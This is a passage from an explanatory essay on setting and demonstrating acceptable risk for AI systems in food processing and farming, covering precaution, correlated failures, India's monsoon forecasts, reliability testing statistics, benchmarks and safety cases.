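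A total can also hide who gains and who loses. If an AI saves a food company $10 million and makes a few hundred customers ill, the total may be positive even though the customers receive none of the money. Economists sometimes reply that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, but that helps customers only if the company pays, and someone with food poisoning often can't tell which meal caused it. The method works better with a separate limit on the harm to any one group.

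### Precaution

Probability estimates are least reliable where the harm could be worst. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent environmental harm when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. *Science, Technology and Innovation* (2025), from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, argues that applying precaution more widely can also stimulate innovation, and that doing so requires more research and monitoring.

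Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk. In the example plant, a manager who refuses the AI as a precaution keeps a procedure that, by the supplier's figures, releases twice as many contaminated lots.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered a narrower version of the precautionary principle in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). It tells people to avoid the worst outcome only when they have no reliable probabilities, some options could have unacceptable results, and they have little to gain beyond what the cautious choice guarantees. The AI in a single food-processing plant does not meet these conditions, because its errors can be counted and halving the number of contaminated lots is a real gain. One model that controls irrigation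 and fertiliser for a region's staple crop comes much closer, because nobody knows how often such a system fails and a lost harvest could cause hunger.

### One fault across a hundred plants

All four methods can go wrong if people apply them only to the average. Take the earlier example of plants that share one AI release system, but with 100 plants instead of 50. Of the 1,000,000 lots they make a year, 10,000 are contaminated before release, or about 192 a week. Hold-and-test wrongly releases 200 of these a year, and the AI releases 100. Now suppose the shared fault, the update that makes the AI pass every lot for a week, has a 1% chance of happening each year.

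| Contaminated lots released by the 100 plants | Hold-and-test | AI release |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | about 4 | about 2 |
| Ordinary year | 200 | 100 |
| Week with the shared fault | does not apply | about 192 |
| Year with the shared fault | does not apply | about 290 |
| Yearly average over the long run | 200 | about 102 |

The fault adds about 190 lots to the two that the AI would have missed that week anyway, so the long-run average is

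100 + 0.01 × 190 ≈ 102

On average, the AI still does much better than hold-and-test, but its faulty week alone causes nearly as much harm as a year of hold-and-test. Hold-and-test would almost never have a week that bad. If its misses are independent of one another, even 15 in one week should happen less than once in a thousand years.

The AI would still do better on average until the yearly chance of the fault reached about 53%, or roughly one bad week every two years. A regulator who looked only at the average could therefore approve a system expected to fail across the whole industry every few years.

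Listeriosis cases probably do more harm if they all occur in one week than if the same number are spread over twelve months. Simultaneous recalls could empty shops, and hospitals and investigators who can handle four contaminated lots in a week may not be able to handle 192. The argument against paying extra to avoid clusters is that each person with listeriosis is just as ill either way, and that avoiding clusters may mean accepting more cases in total.

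Average and concentrated risk therefore need separate limits. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* offers a precedent. Besides its limit on the risk to each person, it proposes treating a single accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. For the 100 plants, the limits might be an average of 200 contaminated lots a year and a maximum of 20 from any one fault. The average limit is easy to meet. To meet the per-fault limit, someone would have to notice and stop a fault within about 17 hours, or the plants would have to make sure that no more than ten of them could share a fault for a week.

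### The cost of waiting

Delay can also do harm. If the AI really misses 1%, each year of delay means the 100 plants release 100 more contaminated lots than they would with the AI. But the 1% is the supplier's figure. Suppose the only other possibility is that the AI misses 4% in these plants. They would then release 400 contaminated lots a year, 200 more than with hold-and-test. On average, adopting the AI now does less harm only if the chance that the supplier is right is above two in three. Below that, it is better to wait, provided somebody uses the time to gather more evidence.

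India's use of AI monsoon forecasts in 2025 is one of the best-documented cases where delaying AI would have left people worse off. Farmers who plant at the first rain can lose the crop if a dry spell follows. The existing official forecasts gave weeks of notice only for Kerala, in the far south, and the date the rains arrive there has little connection with when they reach the rest of the country. Starting in May, the agriculture ministry texted local AI forecasts to about 38 million farmers in 13 states, up to four weeks before the rains.

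*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) compared how well six AI weather models predicted the date when continuous rain begins locally. Two, from Google and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, went into the final system. Before release, Aitken and colleagues required a forecast to beat what farmers could already expect from past seasons and from how long they had waited for rain so far. The AI models alone failed this test beyond one week ahead, so the team combined them with more than a century of rain-gauge records. For the 2000 to 2024 seasons, the combined forecast beat the farmers' baseline by about 15% at one week ahead, on a standard measure of how close stated probabilities come to what happens. The advantage shrank at longer range but lasted to four weeks.

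The 2025 monsoon was hard to forecast because it reached mainland India eight days early, then stalled for more than two weeks. According to the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change*, the early arrival led most people to expect early rain everywhere, while the AI-based forecast predicted the pause. But in seven of the 28 forecast areas, the rains that matter for crops had begun before the first message went out, and the team's scores exclude such late forecasts.

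The benefit to farmers is less certain than the accuracy of the forecasts. PIB's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transforming Indian Agriculture* (2026), an Indian government document, reports that 31–52% of farmers surveyed in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar changed their planting decisions because of the forecasts. This figure is based on farmers' own accounts and measures their decisions, not their incomes. The economist Michael Kremer, who worked on the project, estimates that the forecasts likely generate more than $100 for farmers per dollar of public money. A randomised trial in Odisha, described in PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*, does examine harvests. However, it compares farmers who received both voice calls and texts with farmers who received only texts, so it can show the effect of adding calls but not the value of the forecast itself.

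An earlier trial in Telangana, which used a different forecast, provides better evidence that such forecasts change behaviour. Researchers chose at random which farmers would receive it. Those who had been expecting a shorter season than the forecast predicted spent 34% more before the harvest, according to the Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025). Aitken and colleagues argue that such changes are a better test than one year's profits, because a farmer may sensibly buy drought-resistant seed and then see plenty of rain. But this holds only if farmers understand the forecast correctly, because those who misread it may also change their plans.

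Despite these gaps, the ministry seems to have been right not to wait for proof of higher incomes. Decades of weather records let the researchers test the system on past seasons before anyone relied on it, and another year of study would have left millions of farmers guessing during the 2025 pause. The example plant has no similar record of past lots whose true condition is known, so the monsoon programme doesn't justify hurrying there.

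### Whether advice and control need the same standard

Tests on past seasons suggest that the Telangana forecast is right about 73% of the time, according to J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes. That accuracy would be unacceptable in a machine that approves food for release, but it can be good enough for advice, because a farmer can weigh the forecast against their own knowledge, hedge against an error or ignore it.

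Aitken and colleagues sent farmers probabilities so that they could decide for themselves. A 30% chance of a dry spell after early rain may be too high for a family that lives on one crop, but acceptable to a neighbour with a salary. Telling both simply to plant or to wait would serve one of them badly. Probabilities also help when the forecast is wrong, because farmers who respond differently won't all make the same mistake.

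Still, advice can be as dangerous as control when enough people follow it. If a third of the 38 million recipients planted on a misleading forecast, nearly 13 million farms would be at risk in the same few weeks. And many people take advice at face value, as Wu did with his sesame. Advice from the next large programmes may be harder to check than a forecast of when rain will arrive, because no rain gauge can show whether advice about one farmer's field was right. *The Hunger for Data in Agriculture* (Clément, Colombant and Lim, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership with the AI company Anthropic to give personalised planting advice to farmers in poorer countries.

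A lower standard for advice makes sense when the person receiving it can judge it and safely ignore it, and when a mistake would affect only a few farms. Without those protections, advice should meet nearly the same standard as a system that acts by itself, especially for rare errors that could ruin a crop. An alarm that food plant staff always obey is in practice a control system, even if the supplier calls it advisory.

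### Risks that other people choose

Starr found that people accept risks about a thousand times greater when they choose them, as skiers do, than when someone else imposes them. The figure is rough, but the distinction matters for food. A plant manager chooses the AI and the company keeps the savings, while the people who eat the food bear a risk they didn't choose. Asking every customer for permission isn't practical, and it would let any one of them block a change that made everyone else safer.

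The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a substitute for individual consent in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He argued that imposing a risk on someone is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. By this standard, it is fair to expose a shopper to small risks from many food companies if the same arrangement gives the shopper safer or cheaper food overall.

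An improvement in the average can fail this test. Suppose that 20 of the 200 contaminated lots released by the 100 plants each year are meals for care homes. The AI cuts the total to 100, but it handles these soft, unusual products badly, and 40 of the 100 are care-home meals. The public as a whole is safer, but care-home residents, who are among the people *Listeria* is most likely to kill, face twice the risk. The plants could keep hold-and-test for those meals and use the AI for the rest. Naming the vulnerable groups in advance and setting a limit for each is more workable than requiring that no group ever be worse off, because with enough searching someone can always find a group that loses.

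For small farmers, the imposed risks are economic as well as physical. *Head in the Cloud*, a February 2026 report by the International Panel of Experts on Sustainable Food Systems (IPES-Food), makes this case. Its summary, which appears in Third World Network's *Challenging the false promise of digital agriculture and cultivating innovation* (2026), says technology and agribusiness companies are gaining control of farming through cloud platforms and AI tools. It warns of rising debt, lost knowledge and decisions handed to "distant algorithms, with little accountability". The full report compares three heavily funded technologies with alternatives farmers already use: remote sensing with manual tools for soil health, precision spraying with ecological pest control, and gene-edited seeds with seeds that farmers breed and share. For each, it examines who benefits, who bears the risk and who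 controls the technology.

The panel's remedies would change who decides. Knowledge4Policy's *Head In The Cloud* (2026), a European Commission page about the report, says they include free, prior and informed consent for farmers and Indigenous Peoples, a right to refuse or withdraw from a technology, and stronger competition law. Clément and colleagues, who work with IPES-Food, say they do not want to abandon all digital tools. Thin Ink's *What I've Been Reading*, a journalist's account of the full report, says the report neither romanticises hard physical labour nor rejects mechanisation outright.

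Companies that sell these tools see the choice differently. In SciDev.Net's *Big tech ‘leave poor farmers sidelined’ in AI revolution* (2026), a spokesperson for Bayer, the seed and chemical company, said that extreme weather is making farmers' decisions more complex and that digital tools can improve productivity and reduce risk. The spokesperson added that farmers "are free in which technologies and products they choose". Some public bodies also see large benefits for small farms. UNDP's *How Precision Agriculture can Play a Transformative Role in Smallholder Food Production* (2025), published before the IPES-Food report, says that precision tools can help farmers produce more with less. *Technology diffusion in agriculture*, from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, finds that modern tools can raise productivity and profits but warns that unequal access may widen the gap between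 large and small farms.

Bayer's point about freedom holds best when a farmer first signs up. Lim Li Ching, the report's lead author, told SciDev.Net that farmers may later be unable to leave a company's system without losing their own data and the tools they plan with. If so, the original choice gives them little protection when prices rise or the advice gets worse. IPES-Food goes too far, though, if it means its verdict that corporate digital farming is "failing" to cover every tool with a large company behind it. The monsoon forecasts relied partly on a Google model, but that model was open, a government sent out the results, and farmers could freely ignore the text messages. That arrangement is close to what the panel wants. Giving farmers the right to leave and take their data with them would deal with much of the danger without delaying useful tools.

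Engineers can't settle how much risk is acceptable by producing more data. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote about aircraft and nuclear software whose required safety is beyond what anyone can demonstrate before use. Society can then refuse the system, accept it with limited confidence or set a less strict requirement, at least at first. They argue that lowering the requirement should be an open social and political decision about acceptable risk, and shouldn't be disguised by stretching the technical evidence.

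The example of the 100 plants shows why this decision can't be left to each company. During the faulty week, an average plant releases about two contaminated lots, as many as it used to release in a year. A manager who considers only that plant could reasonably accept a 1% yearly chance of such a week in return for halving the usual number of contaminated lots. All 100 managers could make the same choice without any of them deciding whether the public should face 192 contaminated lots in one week. Someone responsible for the whole food supply has to set a limit on that risk, and the public should have a say in it.

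## What testing can and cannot show

Once someone has set a limit on the risk, the supplier has to show that its system stays within it. The most direct way is to count the system's errors on many cases. A short calculation gives the number needed, which is often more than a company can collect before it wants to rely on the system.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To support a claim that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs a clean run so long that a system with a failure rate of *p* would be unlikely to produce it. If *C* is the confidence level, "unlikely" means a chance of 1 − *C*, so

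(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − *C*

and therefore

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

At 95% confidence, the top of the fraction is ln 0.05, or about −3. When *p* is small, the bottom is close to −*p*, so the tester needs about 3/*p* clean trials.

| Claimed failure rate | Clean trials needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 (about 3,000) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 (about 30,000) |

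The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of *p* or worse would fail at least once in 95% or more of such tests. It is not the chance that the system is good enough, though people easily misread it that way.

In the example plant, the supplier says the AI misses 1% of contaminated lots. Because 1% of all lots are contaminated, the plant would release one contaminated lot in every 10,000 lots made. To support that claim, the plant needs about 30,000 lots without a miss, or three years of output. If it counts only contaminated lots, it needs 299, which also takes three years at 100 a year. The two counts agree because the AI can only miss contamination in lots that are contaminated.

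A supplier whose system misses exactly the 1% it claims would probably fail this test, because the system has only a 5% chance of getting through 299 contaminated lots without a miss. A system that misses 0.1% would pass about 74% of the time. To have a good chance of passing, the supplier needs a system much better than its claim, or a longer test that allows for some misses. Allowing one miss would require 473 contaminated lots, which would take the plant nearly five years. Showing only that the AI is no worse than hold-and-test, which misses 2%, would take 149 contaminated lots without a miss, or a year and a half.

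The same arithmetic applies to smaller tests. In *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests software that learns to control simulated machines, showing with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5% takes 45 trials if none fail and 77 if one does. Testers can sometimes run fewer trials by checking results as they arrive and stopping early, provided they fix the stopping rule in advance. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that controls machines, describes one such method that cut the number of trials by up to 32% without making the conclusions less reliable.

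Short tests can also give the wrong verdict. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) tested each robot skill 100 times and failed any skill that triggered even one safety abort. A skill that aborts 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing this test. Two skills failed with one abort each. On 300 new arrangements of objects, one almost never aborted and the other aborted about 1% of the time.

### Contaminating samples on purpose

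The plant's test takes three years because contamination is rare. The plant could shorten the test by contaminating samples on purpose. Food laboratories often check their methods this way, by adding known bacteria to food, which they call spiking. With 300 spiked samples, the plant could finish the test in weeks, and it would know the right answer for each sample.

Spiked samples may not resemble natural contamination. *Listeria* in a finished product is often sparse and patchy, and cold or cleaning chemicals may have weakened the bacteria. Bacteria grown in a laboratory and stirred into food are usually healthier and more evenly spread. Spiking is a further problem when testing a release system that works from plant records, because adding bacteria to a tray of food does not change the cleaning log, the room temperature or the foot traffic. The plant would have to pair each spiked sample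 with records from a time when contamination occurred, and it may have few of those.

Suppose nine out of ten natural contaminations resemble the spiked samples, and the AI catches all of those but misses 30% of the rest. Its overall miss rate is then 3%, which is worse than hold-and-test, even though it scored perfectly on the spiked samples. The plant-disease models trained on laboratory photographs had much the same problem.

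Spiked samples can still expose a bad system quickly. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that the value of a test depends on how differently good and bad systems perform on it. Suppose a bad system fails a hard trial 90% of the time and a good one fails it 10% of the time. Passing that trial once is as much evidence that a system is good as passing about 4,400 easier trials in a row, if a bad system fails 1 in 1,000 of those and a good one fails 1 in 2,000. The plant should therefore include some very hard samples, such as a few bacteria in one corner of a lot, but it shouldn't treat the miss rate on those samples as the rate customers will face.

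### What a clean record predicts

A manager may care more about whether next year will go well than whether the failure rate is below some limit. An analyst can estimate the chance of a good year using Bayesian statistics, starting with a *prior*, which is what they believe about the failure rate before the test, and revising it as results come in.

One way to represent ignorance is a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Averaged over all those rates, the chance that *n* decisions are all clean is

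∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 1)

By the same calculation, the chance that those *n* decisions and the next *m* are all clean is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing this by the first result gives the chance that the next *m* decisions are clean when the first *n* were:

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

When *m* equals *n*, the probability is just over one half, so a system that has run for any length of time without a failure has only about an even chance of running that long again without one.

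If the AI catches all of its first 299 contaminated lots, about three years' worth, the chance that it catches all 100 in the fourth year is 300/400, or 75%. The chance that it catches all of the next 299 is about 50%.

A uniform prior allows only one chance in a thousand that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and many well-made systems fail less often than that. A supplier could reasonably object that this prior is too pessimistic, but the objection relies on what people believed before the tests rather than on the test results.

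### Failure rates too low to test

Some safety requirements in aviation are too strict to verify by testing alone. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined the requirement that critical systems on airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from a single critical system, and each aircraft has many. But someone with no other evidence would have to watch a system run without failure for a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years, to conclude that it had even a 50% chance of lasting another billion.

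A short test can leave an observer confident that software is highly reliable only if the observer was almost as confident before the test. In one example, software runs for 1,000 hours without failing, and the observer concludes that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have given it a 46% chance before the test began.

In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1991) calculated how long it would take to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing a single copy until it failed would take an average of 1.1 million years, and running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

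Engineers had hoped to avoid such long tests by fixing each fault as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Littlewood and Strigini's figures from testing a command-and-control system show why this approach becomes so slow.

| Failures found and repaired | Total running time on test | Estimated mean time to next failure | Test time as a multiple of that mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
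| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing grew nearly twelvefold, but the mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so the remaining ones take longer to find, and repairing each one helps less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault. Butler and Finelli projected the trend for six programs and found that removing the last fault alone would take 19 to 66 years, even with tests running 1,000 times faster than real use.

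Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. This is less reliable than hoped, because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. If each version failed once in a million runs, and the failures were independent, at least two would fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But in a well-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict.

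Testing can't show that versions fail independently at these rates either. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, the versions fail together once in ten million hours, over 300 times as often as they would if they were independent. A team could run them for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that they were independent.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the problem in 2011 and found that their basic message still held. Faster computers could simulate far more tests, but the simulator might not match reality, and the program that checks the answers might make mistakes. Some requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was required to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for the earlier Sizewell B.

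They also denied having set a fixed limit on how reliable anyone can show software to be, though other writers had often credited them with a limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They held that the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone is willing to pay for. A protection program of a few lines may therefore support a much stronger claim than an air traffic control network.

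A miss rate of 1% is easy to test by comparison, but food production also has a version of the aviation problem. In the earlier example of 100 plants, there was a 1% chance of a faulty update each year. Showing by observation alone that the chance is no higher would take 299 years without such a fault. A year at 100 plants doesn't count as 100 years of observation, because the same update would reach all of them at once. Evidence about that risk has to come mainly from how the supplier checks its updates and from safeguards that still work when the AI is wrong.

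### Starting from a belief that an assessor can defend

Assessors need a disciplined way to state their prior beliefs. A full prior assigns a probability to every possible range of failure rates, and hardly anyone has the evidence for that. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, assessors state only what they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the AI misses no more than 1 in 1,000 contaminated lots". Infinitely many priors fit that statement, so the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion after the test.

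Suppose the plant wants to show that the AI misses no more than 1 in 100. If the test is clean, the least favourable prior puts 90% of the belief at exactly 1 in 1,000, the highest miss rate the assessor's statement allows. It puts the other 10% just above 1 in 100, where an unacceptable system is hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one. In general, let θ be the assessor's starting confidence, ε the miss rate that this confidence refers to and *p* the limit the plant wants to show. After *n* clean trials, the assessor can be at least this confident that the miss rate is within the limit:

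θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

The table shows how many contaminated lots the AI must catch without a miss before that confidence reaches 95%.

| Starting confidence that the AI misses at most 1 in 1,000 | Contaminated lots needed | Time at the example plant |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83 | 10 months |
| 50% | 326 | 3 years 3 months |
| 10% | 569 | 5 years 8 months |

The simpler formula required 299. A well-supported starting belief can therefore shorten testing by more than two years, while a weak one lengthens it by nearly three. The 90% has to rest on evidence such as design reviews or the record of similar systems, and a salesperson's assurance isn't enough. A test with no misses also can't take the assessor below the starting figure. With only this belief to go on, no amount of testing would support a claim that the AI misses fewer than 1 in 1,000.

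*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to a well-known RAND Corporation estimate that automated cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they were as safe as human drivers. The requirement fell to 69 million miles for an assessor who was already 90% confident that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers, and rose to 476 million for one who was only 10% confident. These estimates are now mainly of historical interest, since the leading company, Waymo, had driven only a little over 20 million miles on public roads at the time.

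The same paper suggests that farm vehicles are much easier to assess, because many work in restricted areas where a higher failure rate may be tolerable. To show that a vehicle fails no more than once in 1,000 miles, an assessor with a strong starting belief would need fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles, while the simpler formula would require about 3,000.

A uniform prior, which is meant to express ignorance, can also be less cautious than it sounds. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) compares it with the least favourable prior that assigns the same probabilities to three ranges of failure rate. To be 99% sure that the next 46 decisions will be clean, the uniform prior requires 4,602 clean trials. The least favourable prior requires between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the ranges begin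 and end. The 75% chance of a clean fourth year at the example plant is therefore far from a worst-case estimate.

### What breaks the calculation

All these calculations assume that the trials resemble real use, that they are independent, that somebody knows the right answer to each one and that the system stays the same. Spiked samples may not resemble real use. The other three assumptions can fail even when a plant tests the AI on its own production.

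**Dependent trials.** *Listeria* can survive in one drain for months and contaminate many lots. Suppose the plant's 300 contaminated lots came from 20 such sources, with 15 from each. An AI that catches one lot from a source will probably catch the others too, so the evidence is closer to 20 trials than to 300. Even if the AI had no misses in 20 trials, its true miss rate could be as high as 13.9%. *Physical AI* warns of a similar problem in robot trials that share an operator or a set-up.

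When an assessor doubts that test results are independent, a long run without failures can count against a system. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that the assessor's worst-case confidence may rise at first and then fall as failure-free results accumulate, because a very long run without a failure starts to suggest that the test cases are too easy or that the marking overlooks failures. In some situations, a test with a few failures would justify more confidence than one with none. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, applied the method to a safety monitor for automated cars and found the same rise and fall. They also found that greater doubt about independence meant lower confidence.

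These are worst cases, and a sensible assessor's confidence does not have to fall, but they give the plant good reason to check that its test can detect a miss. For example, the plant could secretly replace a few of the AI's correct answers with wrong ones and see whether the staff who mark the results notice.

To test the AI, the plant needs another method to establish which lots were really contaminated, and that method can be wrong. If the plant uses hold-and-test, it will find about 294 of 300 contaminated lots and miss about six. If the AI misses the same lots, the two methods will agree on every contaminated lot, and the AI will appear to miss nothing when it misses about 2%. A comparison with hold-and-test alone can't show that the AI is better than hold-and-test. The plant needs a more sensitive reference test, perhaps one that takes many more samples from each lot.

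A vote among AI models, such as the one that supplied most of the reference diagnoses for FarmerChat's photographs, can go wrong in the same way. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues, who found that more than 350 language models tended to make the same mistakes. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when different companies built them.

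Strictly speaking, each update to the AI restarts the count of clean trials, because the bound on the miss rate applies only to the configuration tested. If the supplier updates the AI every month, each version will encounter about eight contaminated lots. Even if it catches all eight, its miss rate could still be as high as 31%. Some of the earlier evidence may carry over if the supplier can show that most updates are improvements.

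After a miss, a supplier may want to fix the fault and restart the count from zero. Salako and Muhammad point to earlier work by Littlewood and Wright, who showed that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the fix changed nothing. Otherwise, a supplier could keep patching and restarting until it got a clean run by chance.

### When the records do not separate the errors

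A release system can err by holding back a clean lot or by releasing a contaminated one. Suppose a supplier reports ten errors in 10,000 lots, an accuracy of 99.9%. If all ten errors were clean lots held back, the plant wasted some food. If all ten were contaminated lots released, the system missed 10% of the 100 contaminated lots, five times the rate of hold-and-test.

Using the 2026 version of their method, Salako and Muhammad studied what happens when an assessor knows only the total number of errors and not their types. Not knowing the type makes no difference if there are no errors, but it can matter a great deal after even one. In one of their examples, an assessor who knew the type of error would need about 1,000 times as many further decisions without an error to regain the same confidence as one who knew only the total.

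In another example, no number of clean decisions would be enough to restore confidence. The assessor's stated beliefs allowed that a good system might almost never make one of the two types of error. Under the least favourable prior, a single error of that type then rules out the possibility that the system is good. An assessor who knew only the total number of errors would not discover this, and would believe that a manageable amount of extra testing could do so. A plant should therefore record missed contamination and false alarms separately from the first day, because it may be unable to tell them apart later.

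### Why benchmark scores do not supply the missing figure

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with agreed answers, which developers use to compare models. The result is usually an average score, which can hide the errors that matter most. At the example plant, a program that released every lot without testing it would be 99% accurate but would miss every contaminated lot.

Most benchmarks also contain too few cases to measure rare failures. Kaur examined sets of prompts that testers use to provoke harmful answers from language models. One widely used set has 520 prompts, enough to test for a type of harm that occurs once in 100 answers, but existing sets are several orders of magnitude too small for rare and catastrophic harms. When testing for a harm rate of around 1 in 10,000, one harmful answer is about 26 times stronger as evidence than getting no harmful answers from all 520 prompts.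 At 1 in 100, the absence of harmful answers is the stronger evidence, so benchmarks are still useful for more common harms.

More test cases would not be enough. Kaur adds that they must also represent real operating conditions, and that a good score must reflect safe behaviour in general rather than skill at that test. Neither is likely to be true for a food plant that relies on a published score, since the test cases probably came from somewhere else.

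A higher accuracy score may not mean a proportionate gain in reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and measured whether the models gave consistent results on repeated runs, coped with small changes, failed predictably and avoided severe errors. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Models have advanced since the study appeared in February, so the gap may have narrowed, but a buyer can't tell whether it has from an accuracy score alone.

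The manager at the example plant should therefore ask how many contaminated lots the supplier's 1% is based on. If the supplier tested the AI on 50 and it caught them all, the test supports only the claim that the AI misses no more than 5.8% of contaminated lots. That limit is nearly three times the miss rate of the procedure the AI would replace.

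## Safety cases and independent safeguards

A supplier that has tested its AI on only 50 contaminated lots can spend years collecting more, look for other evidence for the 1% figure, or, most probably, do some of both. Somebody then has to judge whether all the evidence together is strong enough. Engineers do this with a *safety case*, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Britain has required one for every offshore oil and gas installation since the 1990s, after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

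The argument is much easier to make if the plant also has an *independent safeguard*, a check or limit that still works when the AI model is wrong.

### A safety case for the release system

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for the safety cases of autonomous machines, under a contract with a British defence laboratory. A case starts from a claim such as "the system is adequately safe", which is too vague for any evidence to support. The writer makes the claim precise, then divides it into smaller claims until evidence can settle each one. In the argument, the writer explains why the smaller claims together are enough to support the larger one. Any claim the writer leaves unsupported is an assumption.

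For the example plant, the main claim might be that version 4 of the release system, used on sliced cooked meat from Line 1, misses no more than 1% of contaminated lots. This claim depends on at least five smaller ones.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The AI passed a large enough test | It caught all of 299 contaminated lots | The reference test may have missed the same lots as the AI |
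| The test lots resemble lots from Line 1 | A comparison of products, equipment and seasons | The supplier collected its lots at other plants |
| The AI receives accurate data | Calibration records and the swabbing plan | *Listeria* may live in a drain that nobody swabs |
| Line 1 runs the version that the supplier tested | Settings that block automatic updates | The supplier may still have remote access |
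| Staff would soon notice if the AI began to fail | Laboratory tests on a random sample of released lots | A small sample could miss even a complete failure |

A supplier with 50 lots fails at the first row, and even with 299 lots its case would be weak at the second. There the writer applies a result from one set of lots to another, relying only on a judgement that the two sets are similar. The plant-disease models that did well only on laboratory photographs would have passed the first row and failed the second.

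Writers of safety cases call a reason for doubt a *defeater*. Some defeaters only weaken the support for a claim, as when the plant learns that all the test lots came from elsewhere. Others are evidence that the claim is false, such as four misses among the first 100 contaminated lots at the plant. Bloomfield and colleagues want the writer to record both kinds in the case and answer them. The plant could answer the doubt about where the test lots came from by testing the AI on its own lots. It could also narrow the claim to the products and seasons that the supplier's test covered, and keep hold-and-test for everything else.

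### The problem of confirmation bias

A company usually writes a safety case because it wants to use the system, and people who set out to show that something is safe tend to find that it is. Nancy Leveson made this objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), and wanted analysts to try to show that a system is unsafe. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case but caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded that people generally believed the aircraft was safe anyway after some 30 years of flying, and that this belief had undermined work on the safety case.

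Bloomfield and colleagues partly anticipate the objection. They list personal bias among the doubts that a safety case may have to address, and suggest writing a counter-case that tries to refute the main claim. But they don't study methods for reducing bias, and a team that wants approval can write a weak counter-case. A counter-case answers the objection only if the critic who writes it has full access to the data and nothing to gain from approval. At the example plant, this critic could be a microbiologist from a supermarket that buys the meat, because the supermarket would suffer from a recall but wouldn't share the savings from the AI.

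The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US expert committee's report on machines that can injure people, calls for manufacturers to demonstrate safety before broad use. It also proposes advance outside review, like that of the boards that approve research on human subjects.

Setting the pass mark in advance also limits bias. Tan did this when using AI to help analyse part of an aircraft wing. The AI-written design program passed all 23 automatic checks, and the calculated stresses looked favourable. But Tan did not have enough evidence that a more detailed calculation would give the same stresses, so the stress results did not pass and went to engineering judgement. Without the preset rule, it would have been tempting to accept them.

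### Evidence besides test results

In a design review, engineers trace what the AI can read and what it can change. They might find that the release system cannot edit the cooking log, or that it treats a missing swab result as negative. They learn much less about the model's judgement. Reviewers can compare ordinary software with a written description of what it should do, but the National Academies committee points out that a learned component's specification is its training examples.

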